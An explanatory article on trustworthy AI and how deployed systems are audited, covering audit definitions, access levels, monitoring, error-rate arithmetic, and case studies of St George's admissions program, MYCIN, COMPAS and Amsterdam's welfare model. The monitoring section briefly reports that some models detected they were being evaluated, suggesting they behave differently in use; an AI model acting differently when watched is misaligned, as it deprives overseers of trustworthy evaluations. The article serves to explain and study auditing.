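# What AI Practitioners Have Expected of Trustworthy AI, and How Systems in Use Are Audited

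## What trustworthiness and auditing mean for an AI system in use

Trustworthy AI usually means artificial intelligence that deserves the reliance people place on it, and an AI audit systematically checks whether a given system does. Both terms come up wherever software helps decide who gets a job interview or which patient a doctor sees first. Practitioners, the people who build and run such systems, have come to expect more of them since the 1970s. Agreement with human experts once seemed enough. Practitioners later began to expect equal error rates for different groups of people, written requirements, evidence that a system works in daily use, and review by outsiders.

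### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing itself, and the two may not match. A family may trust a smoke alarm with a dead battery, while their neighbour takes down a working one because cooking sets it off. Duenser and Douglas (2023) make the same distinction for AI in *Who to Trust, How and Why*. They warn that too much trust leads people to use a system where it is unsafe, and too little leads them to leave a good one unused.

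The family has never tested the sensor and instead relies on the manufacturer and whoever certified the product. People who use an AI system rely on the software and also trust its supplier, which Duenser and Douglas call the duality of trust. They use this idea to answer critics who reject the phrase "trustworthy AI" on the grounds that people can rely on a machine but it cannot betray them. In their account, trustworthiness can be a property of either the software or its supplier. People can also rely on a product without trusting its supplier. Someone who dislikes a company's values may still use its product because a regulator backs it or an employer insists.

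There is less agreement on what makes a system deserve reliance. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) describes trustworthiness in general terms, as the properties of a system that justify relying on it. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, found no single answer as to which properties those are. Some researchers stress transparency, others technical reliability, and others the institutions around the system, and these ideas sometimes conflict. A program that gives sound medical advice may also be unreliable on law, so calling a system "trustworthy" is incomplete without naming the task.

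A practitioner is someone who designs, builds, deploys or maintains AI systems for a living. This includes the engineer who trains a model and the hospital IT specialist who connects it to patient records, but not the nurse who reads its alerts. A programmer who has an AI tool write some code is also excluded, as a well-informed user. Published work does not always follow this definition. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports what "practitioners" said at three workshops on monitoring AI systems in use, held in 2025 by the US standards agency NIST. The participants included model developers and companies that deploy models, but also outside evaluators, who are closer to auditors.

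### What an audit is

*Auditing AI* (2026) is an open-access MIT Press book by the Marquand House Collective, a group of researchers connected with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. It defines an audit, as Diakopoulos quotes it in *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026), as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to an AI system. Without a claim or standard to check against, an evaluator can describe a system but cannot judge whether it falls short. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, which requires auditors to be separate from the team that engineered the system, examine a specific target, and aim to hold someone to account. A product team's tests of its own product may be valuable, but Diakopoulos would call them evaluation or assurance rather than an audit.

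An internal audit is carried out by staff of the organisation that builds or runs the system, provided they work separately from its engineers. Its weakness is credibility, since organisations carry out internal audits in different ways and rarely show outsiders the results, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?*. An external audit is carried out by outsiders, whether the company hired them, a law required them or they acted on their own initiative. Scholars disagree about how to classify auditors whom the company hires. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call them external and reserve "third-party" for auditors whom the company did not hire, such as regulators and journalists. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract internal. The concern behind this disagreement is that a company that picks and pays its auditor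 has some influence over the result, so readers of an "external" audit need to know who paid for it.

Audits also differ in the standard they apply, so a system can pass one and fail another. Cen and Alur draw a comparison with American cars, where one federal agency checks that vehicles meet safety rules and another checks the fuel economy that manufacturers advertise. AI auditors likewise test systems against the law and against their makers' claims, and some also test them against ethical principles that no law contains.

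Audits also differ in what access the auditor has. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and look at outputs, much as a chatbot user does. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities a language model assigned to the words it might have produced. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers training data, documentation, and the developer's own test results.

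Suppose a company has trained a chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons. An auditor with black-box access can try a thousand phrasings and count the refusals. One with white-box access can also train the model a little more and see whether the refusals stop, which matters if customers will be able to train it too.

Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. It exposes no trade secrets, the same test works on differently built systems, and whatever the auditor observes is the system's own behaviour. But they concede that an auditor can learn nothing from outputs alone about the developer's intentions or working practices. Casper and colleagues are more critical, arguing that there are far too many possible inputs to try and that a developer who knows the test questions can fix the answers to those and leave the fault in place. Both groups think auditors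 need more than black-box access in some cases, and they differ mainly on how often.

Finally, audits differ in timing. A deployed system is one already used on real people or work. An audit before deployment can prevent harm, but the auditors have to imagine the conditions of use. After deployment, they can examine what actually happened, though people may already have been harmed. Outsiders seldom have the choice, because they can audit an unreleased system only if the company invites them or a law gives them access.

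Audit reports often leave out information that readers need. *Audit Cards* (2025) names six things a report should state: who the auditors are, the scope, the method, what access the auditors had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Most of the evaluation reports it examined omitted important information, including conflicts of interest and the level of access.

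### How monitoring differs from an audit

Monitoring is the continuous collection of data on how a deployed system behaves, usually by its operator. For example, a bank might chart how many loan applications its software turns down each day. An audit is an independent examination, for instance of whether those refusals were lawful or whether the chart counts the right thing. *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* (2025), a guide by the Institute of Internal Auditors for organisations of all kinds, makes management responsible for monitoring its own controls and internal auditors responsible for independent assurance, which can include testing the monitoring itself. Audits can also run continuously, so frequency does not reliably distinguish them from monitoring.

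Tests before release cannot replace monitoring. Many AI systems give different answers to the same input, and real users do things that no tester thought of. Rao and colleagues add an odder reason: some models have detected that they were under evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. They define monitoring very broadly, as any kind of measurement after release, and sort it by what the operator watches:

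- whether the system still does its job
- whether the service stays up
- how people interact with it
- security
- compliance with rules
- wide effects on human wellbeing

Agreed methods are scarce for all six. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one workshop participant told NIST.

### From fair-housing tests to algorithm audits

Much AI auditing descends from field experiments rather than from accounting. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces it to studies of racial discrimination in housing, which economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s. In the best-known later version, researchers write two equivalent résumés, randomly assign them names such as Emily and Lakisha, and send them to real employers. Since the qualifications match, a difference in replies points to the name. Researchers have also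 sent actors in person, which tests face-to-face treatment but makes the result harder to interpret, because two people never differ in race alone.

Sandvig and colleagues proposed using this method on internet platforms. They recognised that a housing study estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, while an audit of a search engine targets one company, which can be expected to fight back. Courts had accepted the classic experiments, as Urman and colleagues (2024) point out, but Sandvig and colleagues feared in 2014 that the computer version would break both the platforms' terms of service and an American law against unauthorised computer access. AI audits also differ from financial audits in how much the company cooperates. A company under financial audit has to hand over its records, but AI auditors typically work from outside without consent, as Danaé Metaxa,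 a co-author of *Auditing AI*, explains in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026).

People were auditing algorithms before the practice had a name. American Airlines ran SABRE, a booking system that travel agents used to reserve flights with many airlines. Agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and American listed its own flights first, even when they were longer and more expensive. Rival airlines compiled data on the search results, and Metaxa counts this work among the earliest AI audits. American's president told Congress that the company had built the system to give its own flights preferential display. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

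Auditors today gather evidence in five main ways, and often combine them.

- They send test inputs and record the outputs. Metaxa's group asked chatbots thousands of questions about abortion law and compared the answers with the law of each US state. Average accuracy was about 78%, but it ranged from 44% in North Dakota to 99% in Vermont. The method needs a reliable answer key, and it covers only the questions someone thought to ask.
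- They create simulated users, known as sock puppets: accounts that a program operates as though a person were behind them. The auditor controls every trait of the invented user, at the price of feeding false data to the platform.
- They ask real users to donate data, such as their search results or social media feeds. This shows what people actually saw, but volunteers may not resemble everyone else, and an auditor who did not vary the conditions will struggle to say what caused a difference.
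- They read code and documents. Sandvig and colleagues warn that nobody should expect to find a line of code marked "discriminate", since the fault may appear only when the code meets particular data. Documents have gaps, too: according to Verma and colleagues, developers often treat record-keeping as optional.
- They interview the people who built, bought or use the system. Interviews can uncover reasons and responsibilities that no output reveals, as far as memory and candour allow.

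While lobbying on the EU's AI law in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated, and Google had an interest in making it. Sandvig and colleagues, who had no such interest, also doubted that code alone would reveal much. They point out that programmers who could read part of Reddit's ranking code still disagreed about what it did, and some fed it data to find out. They preferred to test platforms from outside, and found it most promising to have many paid or volunteer users act as the testers.

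### Four ways to count errors

Many audits consist mainly of counting mistakes, and the same number of mistakes can look mild or alarming depending on the total it is divided by. For example, a hypothetical lender has 1,000 borrowers, 100 of whom will fail to repay, and its software flags 250 borrowers as likely to default.

| | Will default | Will repay | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 |
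| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are wrongly flagged, 180 of 900, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who are missed, 30 of 100, or 30%. Sensitivity is one minus the false negative rate, or 70%. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, 70 of 250, or 28%.

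So the software catches most defaulters, and yet nearly three out of four people it flags would have repaid. There is no contradiction. People who repay outnumber defaulters nine to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces a great many false flags. The general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

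With the lender's figures, the positive predictive value is 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.18), or 0.28. In a group of 1,000 people of whom 300 will default, the same software with the same error rates would flag 210 of the defaulters and 140 of the others. Its positive predictive value would rise to 60%, only because defaults are more common in this group. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The lender's software is right about 790 people in 1,000, while a useless program that never flagged anybody would be right about 900.

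An auditor needs to know the actual outcomes to fill in such a table, but a lender that rejects every applicant its software flags never learns which of them would have repaid.

### Evidence that expectations changed

Error rates describe systems. Whether practitioners came to expect different things of those systems is a question about people, and it takes other evidence.

Hindsight cannot alter documents of the time, such as design papers and published principles, but they record what someone chose to publish, often in loose language. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discussed trust in AI and found that they often used "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably. 108 of the papers discussed trust in connection with transparency or explanations, and many of these assumed that explaining a system would make people trust it. A surge of such papers shows what researchers were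 thinking about, but it is weak evidence of what engineers demanded before they released a product.

Interviews can reveal people's reasons, but they usually reach few people, and those people may misremember or give the socially approved answer. Sandvig and colleagues cite survey research in which self-reports were wrong up to half the time on questions with such an answer, such as whether someone had voted. An engineer asked whether fairness matters at work is under similar pressure to give the approved answer.

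Repeated surveys come closest to measuring change, if they ask comparable people the same question in different years. This is hard to do in AI because the workforce and products change so quickly. People asked about "AI" in 2026 think of different software than people asked in 2018 did. Surveys of trust also measure only attitudes, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cautions that people may misjudge how trustworthy a system is. Users' trust in a tool can fall even as the tool improves, if they have only just begun to notice its mistakes.

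## A medical school's admissions program, 1979 to 1988

In 1979 Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, completed a computer program that scored applicants to decide whom the school would interview. He took the close match between its results and those of the staff who had been doing the job as evidence that it worked. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's law on racial discrimination, found that the program had marked applicants down for being women or for having non-European names, as the staff it imitated had done.

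### How the program scored applicants

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, staff at St George's rejected about three-quarters of applicants on the written application alone, and about 70% of those interviewed received an offer. Franglen, one of the staff who read the applications, thought a computer could take over the work. He studied how he and his colleagues made their decisions and wrote a program to imitate those decisions. He also hoped the program would be fairer, because it would apply the same rules to everyone, whereas two people might disagree about the same form.

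Franglen then adjusted the program until its results resembled the panel's. *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that by 1979 the program's gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's. The program and the panel both assessed that year's applicants, and according to IEEE Spectrum they agreed 90–95% of the time. Correlation and agreement are different measures, since two sets of scores can correlate perfectly even if one is always ten points higher. The school's administrators were satisfied with the results, and by 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

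The national application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth and classed each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". Regardless of academic record, an applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost an average of three points because of their sex.

### How the makers of MYCIN tested it

Franglen's test was ordinary for its time. Researchers building expert systems, programs meant to do work that normally needed a specialist, judged them largely by comparing them with specialists. O'Keefe and O'Leary, in a survey of how developers tested such programs, quote a 1984 definition of an expert system as a model of expert reasoning that reaches "the same conclusions the expert would reach". By that definition, a program that disagreed with the expert hardly counted as an expert system. Balci and Smith (1986),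 in *Validation of Expert System Performance*, noted that most definitions mentioned performance close to a human expert's, yet most testing was ad hoc and informal.

MYCIN, a Stanford University program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections, was one of the few programs whose makers tested them carefully. Doctors often have to treat such infections before a laboratory has identified the cause, so several prescriptions may be defensible. In two early studies, specialists approved of about 75% of MYCIN's advice. But they knew they were judging a computer, and one objected that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". In *The Problem of Evaluation* (1984), MYCIN's makers recall that they had wanted 90% approval before anyone used the program on patients. They did not know whether human specialists could reach that figure.

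Yu, Fagan and colleagues describe their third study in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed a treatment for every case from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case, and put them in random order and a standard format to hide which came from the computer.

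For each case, eight specialists from other institutions wrote what they would prescribe, then rated every prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Nobody had told them that a computer was involved. The table shows some of the results, combining the two favourable ratings.

| Prescriber | Favourable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where a majority of judges approved, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable infection |
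|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first among the ten prescribers, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings, on ten cases. The differences among all ten were larger than chance would explain, but that does not show MYCIN was better than that faculty member, because the student in last place did so much worse than everyone else. The study does support the more modest claim that specialists who did not know where the advice came from rated the program about as highly as Stanford's own experts, which was still remarkable in 1979.

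Everyone's marks were low because the judges disagreed with one another. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student on the project, reanalysed the ratings and found that two judges would disagree about whether a prescription was acceptable roughly four times in ten. The human experts could not have met the original 90% target either.

### What agreement with experts can establish

MYCIN's makers considered judging the program by what happened to patients instead, but rejected the idea because some patients die despite the best available treatment and others recover despite the wrong one. A laboratory may also find a rare bacterium that no sensible doctor would have expected. So, as they explain in *The Problem of Evaluation*, they scored the program's advice as correct whenever it matched the specialists', even if both later proved wrong. This was reasonable given such unreliable outcomes, and Yu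 and colleagues also checked whether each treatment would have worked against the organism the laboratory eventually identified.

St George's had no second check of this kind. No laboratory test can show which 18-year-olds will make good doctors, and the school never saw how the people it rejected would have done. MYCIN's judges also came from outside Stanford, while Franglen compared his program with the panel it was meant to imitate. Close agreement showed that he had imitated the panel well, but his test could not show whether the panel chose well, or even lawfully.

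A hypothetical example shows how uninformative the agreement figure was. Suppose a panel considers 2,000 applicants, turns 60 of them away because of their sex or race, and gives their interviews to 60 others. A program that copied all the panel's academic judgements but ignored sex and race would reverse 120 decisions. It would therefore agree with the panel 94% of the time, within the range reported for Franglen's program. A program that also copied the prejudice would agree 100% of the time and look better. So a developer who keeps adjusting a program to match such a panel more closely is adjusting it towards discrimination, whether or not they mean to.

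Modern hiring software can have the same fault. In *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, Kelly-Lyth (2023) imagines an employer whose model accurately predicts which recruits will get good reviews and quick promotion. If the managers who write the reviews favour men, the model accurately predicts their favouritism, and Kelly-Lyth doubts that courts should accept this as accuracy.

Lowry and Macpherson stressed that Franglen's program introduced no new bias and only reflected the bias that already existed. That is partly fair to Franglen, but under the old system an applicant with a foreign name might have been lucky enough to get a fair-minded reader. Once the program took over, the consistency Franglen had hoped for meant that every such applicant was penalized.

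### How two lecturers raised the alarm

Some people at the school knew about the problem years before it became public. IEEE Spectrum describes an internal review in which staff questioned the rules on names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, complained that the program discriminated. *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) quotes a confidential memo recording that Evans's manager told him to keep the matter quiet in case Collier heard of it.

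Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, had worked on racial discrimination for years. He had noticed a handwritten number on the forms of applicants he interviewed and suspected it determined who got an interview. He sent the dean four letters about how the school selected students and received one reply, which did not address his concerns. The dean also told him in a corridor that he would not understand the computer program.

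Late in 1986 Collier happened to walk past an open office door while Evans was using the program. He asked Evans to enter the applicant as a Caucasian man, and the score was 19, low enough for an interview. He then had Evans change the same applicant to a non-Caucasian woman, and the score rose to 37, high enough to mean rejection. Collier published this account 34 years later, but the 18-point difference equals the sum of the penalties for name and sex in IEEE Spectrum's history. When Franglen came into the room, Collier told him that the program was illegal, and Franglen replied that it used to be worse.

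The next day Collier and Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist and fellow senior lecturer, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality. They had recently published an article accusing several other London medical schools of racist and sexist selection. Colleagues shunned Collier and told him he had lost any chance of becoming a professor, although the school eventually promoted him and he later received a public apology. Burke's profession also ostracised him for some years, according to the Camden New Journal's *Roots of racism in a hallowed profession*.

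### What the Commission found and what the school did

The Commission examined how the program classified and scored applicants, and what the staff knew about it. It published its report on 25 February 1988. Lowry and Macpherson reported that as many as 60 of the roughly 2,000 people who applied each year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race.

Sixty people were 3% of applicants, but the school interviewed only about a quarter of applicants, or 500 people, so the sixty equaled about one in eight of those interviewed. If the sixty had done as well at interview as everyone else, about 40 of them would have received offers. Over the four years in which the program did all the screening, nearly 170 people could have missed out on offers this way. The school tried to trace those who might have been affected and offered places to three.

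The Commission could have served the school with a non-discrimination notice, a formal order under the Race Relations Act, but decided against it. St George's had cooperated fully. Four days after the report came out, a minister told Parliament that the school had accepted that the allegations were proven and had revised its admissions procedures (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988).

Much of the Commission's criticism concerned the school's staff. Many had no idea what the program contained, and those who did know had failed to report the bias. The Commission recommended that everyone involved in computer-aided selection should find out what the program contains, that no one person should have sole responsibility for any stage, and that selectors should be trained to recognise and avoid discrimination. By this standard, users of a program had to know how it reached its scores, even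 if those scores closely matched past decisions.

Times Higher Education's *Figure it out* notes that Black and Asian students seemed well represented at St George's in every year. About 12% of the school's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. But a school that attracts many applicants from ethnic minorities can admit a good number of them and still turn others away unfairly. Detecting this requires comparing the share of applicants admitted from each group, a comparison that is also central to New York City's much later bias audit law for hiring tools. Nobody could make this comparison for British medical schools, because the application form did not record race. The Commission recommended adding a question about race, and the government said it would open talks with the admissions bodies about monitoring applicants.

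### Why a program was easier to catch than a panel

If Collier had accused the panel, its members could have given some other reason for each rejection, such as a dull personal statement. He could not have tested them by resubmitting the same form under a different name, because he could not have expected them to forget the first one. He and Evans ran the equivalent test on the program on the spot. It resembled sending employers matching résumés under different names, but it was far better controlled, because the applicant was identical in every other respect and the program scored consistently.

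Investigators could also look at the program's rules. The St George's program had categories for "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian", which came close to the line of code marked "discriminate" that Sandvig and colleagues would later warn auditors not to expect. A program whose rules are learned from past data may contain no such label, but an auditor who can rerun an application with one detail changed can still check whether the score differs.

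Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms can make discrimination much easier to prove, but only if requirements are in place that let people examine the decision process. Kelly-Lyth agrees that automation can make discriminatory criteria easier to trace, but adds that in practice outsiders can rarely see how the systems work. At St George's, once Collier was in front of the screen, changing one entry was enough to expose the bias. By then the program had been rejecting people for four years, and he got to see it only because Evans had left his door open.

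## Two public risk scores: COMPAS in Florida and the welfare check in Amsterdam

COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to offend again. Its developer, Northpointe, kept the calculations secret, so the journalists who audited it in 2016 could not change one entry and watch the score move, as Collier had at St George's. They instead compared thousands of scores with what the defendants later did. They concluded that the score was biased against Black people, and Northpointe replied that a given score meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. The same data supported both claims, which relied on different measures of fairness. When Amsterdam later built a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation, the city knew it had to choose between such measures and did so in advance. It dropped the model after a trial on live applications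 because it could not show that the model did not discriminate.

### How ProPublica audited COMPAS

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, reported in its original story that the scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Race is not one of the questions. Each defendant gets a score from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whether to hold people in jail before trial.

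Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), four ProPublica journalists, describe their method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They chose Broward County because it is large and Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running up to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found that just under 4% of the matches were wrong. They used the sheriff's classification of race.

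They also had to decide what counted as reoffending. According to Northpointe's user guide, the score predicted a new offence within two years, so the journalists counted anyone arrested and booked into jail for a new crime in that time. They left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. After removing people with too short a record, they had 7,214 defendants for the comparison of errors.

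ProPublica had less than black-box access because it had only the scores real people had received and could not submit its own cases.

There was little earlier work to compare it with. Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh had reviewed 19 American risk tools in 2013 and found that most had been validated in only one or two studies, often by the tool's own developers. On racial bias, Desmarais told ProPublica, "The data do not exist." But Northpointe had compared the races in its own 2009 study. It measured how often the score correctly ranked two defendants by risk, and got 69% for white defendants and 67% for Black defendants, compared with 50% for a coin toss. By that measure, the score worked about equally well for both groups. ProPublica's own ranking figures were lower, but also nearly identical for the two races.

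ProPublica also examined what kinds of mistakes the score made about each group. It took the method from a 2006 study in which Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army examined a rival score. Whiteacre found that, among 532 men in a work-release program, the score wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high-risk, compared with 27.7% of white men.

### What ProPublica found

ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The first two rows below follow from its published counts.

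| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have had a low score. The gap in false positives remained when ProPublica counted only high scores, with a rate for Black defendants about three times the rate for white defendants. Northpointe's separate score for violent crime also had a gap, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. Only one in five of the people it flagged went on to commit a violent offence.

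The journalists also ran a regression, a statistical method for comparing people who are alike in other respects. They estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score, given the same age, sex, criminal history, type of charge and later reoffending. This is weaker evidence than the error rates because the journalists sorted age into three bands and assumed that every prior offence adds the same amount. If Northpointe's formula uses age and record differently, part of the mismatch can look like an effect of race. Shortly before publication, Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of the formula, including that it uses education and employment, but not the calculations that would have shown whether this happened.

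### Northpointe's reply and the criticisms of the audit

In a letter that ProPublica quoted in its story, Northpointe rejected the analysis and defended the accuracy of its test. Its main argument was that a given score meant the same for Black and white defendants, and ProPublica's own counts largely support this. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. If anything, the score slightly understated the risk for Black defendants, so a judge had no reason to discount a score of 7 because the defendant was Black.

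The same defence fails for women. Of the people COMPAS rated high risk, 61% of the men but only 47.5% of the women reoffended within two years, so a high score did mean different things for men and women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

ProPublica also made a mistake preparing its data. Its records stopped on 1 April 2016, so it had less than two years of follow-up for anyone scored after 1 April 2014. It dropped such people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. This inflated the overall reoffending rate, which *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts at about 36% after correction, instead of 45%. The correction lowers the positive predictive value, because a smaller share of the flagged people count as reoffenders. ProPublica's central finding still holds, because the correction barely changes the false positive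 rate, which is calculated only among people who did not reoffend, or the false negative rate, which is calculated only among those who did.

Both sides' figures count arrests, and some crimes never lead to one. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the records exaggerate the difference in base rates, and some of the score's "correct" predictions about Black defendants are correct only because of how the police behave. Reanalysing the Broward data cannot rule this out. A 2013 Canadian study of another risk score, which ProPublica cites, raised the same possibility about its own results.

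### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe defended equal positive predictive value, while ProPublica objected to unequal false positive rates. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that makes mistakes generally cannot equalize both measures.

Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write PPV for the positive predictive value and FNR for the false negative rate. The number who will reoffend is N × p, and the score flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the N × (1 − p) people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

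false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the equation in this form in 2016, in a paper prompted by the COMPAS dispute. It only rearranges the definitions, so it holds regardless of how the score works or whether anyone meant to discriminate.

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people will reoffend and the score flags 350 of them. Since only 60% of flags are correct, it must flag about 583 people in total, 233 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is therefore 233 out of the 500 who will not reoffend, or 0.47. In the second group the base rate is 0.3, so 300 people will reoffend and the score flags 210 of them. It flags 350 people in total, 140 of them wrongly, so the false positive rate is 140 out of 700, or 0.20.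 Although the PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

The developer could lower the cut-off for one group or raise it for the other until the error rates matched, but then a flag would be more likely to be correct in one group than in the other. With a false positive rate of 0.20 and a false negative rate of 0.30 in both groups, 78% of flags would be correct in the first group and 60% in the second. The developer would also be setting the cut-off by race, which is what many people mean by discrimination.

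The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, because the right-hand side of the equation is then the same for both groups. It also disappears if the score never flags anyone wrongly, since PPV is then 1 and both false positive rates are zero. In Broward County, the base rates differed and the score flagged some people wrongly.

This does not show that the gap ProPublica found had to be as large as it was. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. With ProPublica's counts in the equation, the difference in base rates alone would make it about 1.6 times as high. The score also caught a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, which multiplies that ratio by another 1.4, and its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants lowers it a little. Northpointe can therefore use the arithmetic to rebut the charge that any gap at all proves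 the score was badly made, but not to settle which gap a court should accept. A judge interpreting a high score cares about its predictive value, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the false positive rate, because a judge who relies on a mistaken high score sends that defendant to jail.

The dispute drew many researchers into the study of algorithmic fairness, and the Broward dataset became a standard one for testing their ideas. After 2016, anyone who promised a fair score could expect to be asked which measure of fairness they meant.

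### How Amsterdam's model worked

Amsterdam began designing its welfare model, Smart Check, in 2019. The same year, it emerged that the Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over this in 2021. Amsterdam's officials wanted to show that a city could do better than the national government had.

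Three news organisations, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, jointly investigated the project and published their findings in 2025. Most of the history here comes from their main article, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass the file to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or turn up at their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's initial check. The city hoped it would flag fewer people for investigation and find more real errors among them, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

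*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, gives the technical details of Smart Check. It was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from each piece of information, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age. They also left out postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model sent any application scoring above 0.56 for investigation.

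The Amsterdam model had learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Investigators' prejudices could have shaped the results, as the panel's had at St George's, and the city admitted that deciding which cases had been worth investigating involved subjective judgement. Past investigations were also a poor sample of ordinary applicants. More than half of the files in the training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

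### Choosing a measure of fairness

The City of Amsterdam told its developers in *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) to think about who might suffer from a model's mistakes before choosing a measure of fairness. It also warned that removing a sensitive characteristic often changes nothing. In the handbook's invented example, a British school removes nationality from its admissions model, but the model keeps rejecting foreigners because postcodes carry much the same information.

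For Smart Check, the city chose what it called the false positive share, which is the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that groups should bear equally. It also considered the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong (one minus the positive predictive value), but thought this measured the model's efficiency more than harm to vulnerable people. Lighthouse calculated four measures for the first version of the model.

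| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

This is the same pattern as in COMPAS. Flags were more reliable for non-Dutch applicants, but a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong was far more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one with nothing wrong. Someone in Northpointe's position could have defended this version by citing the second row.

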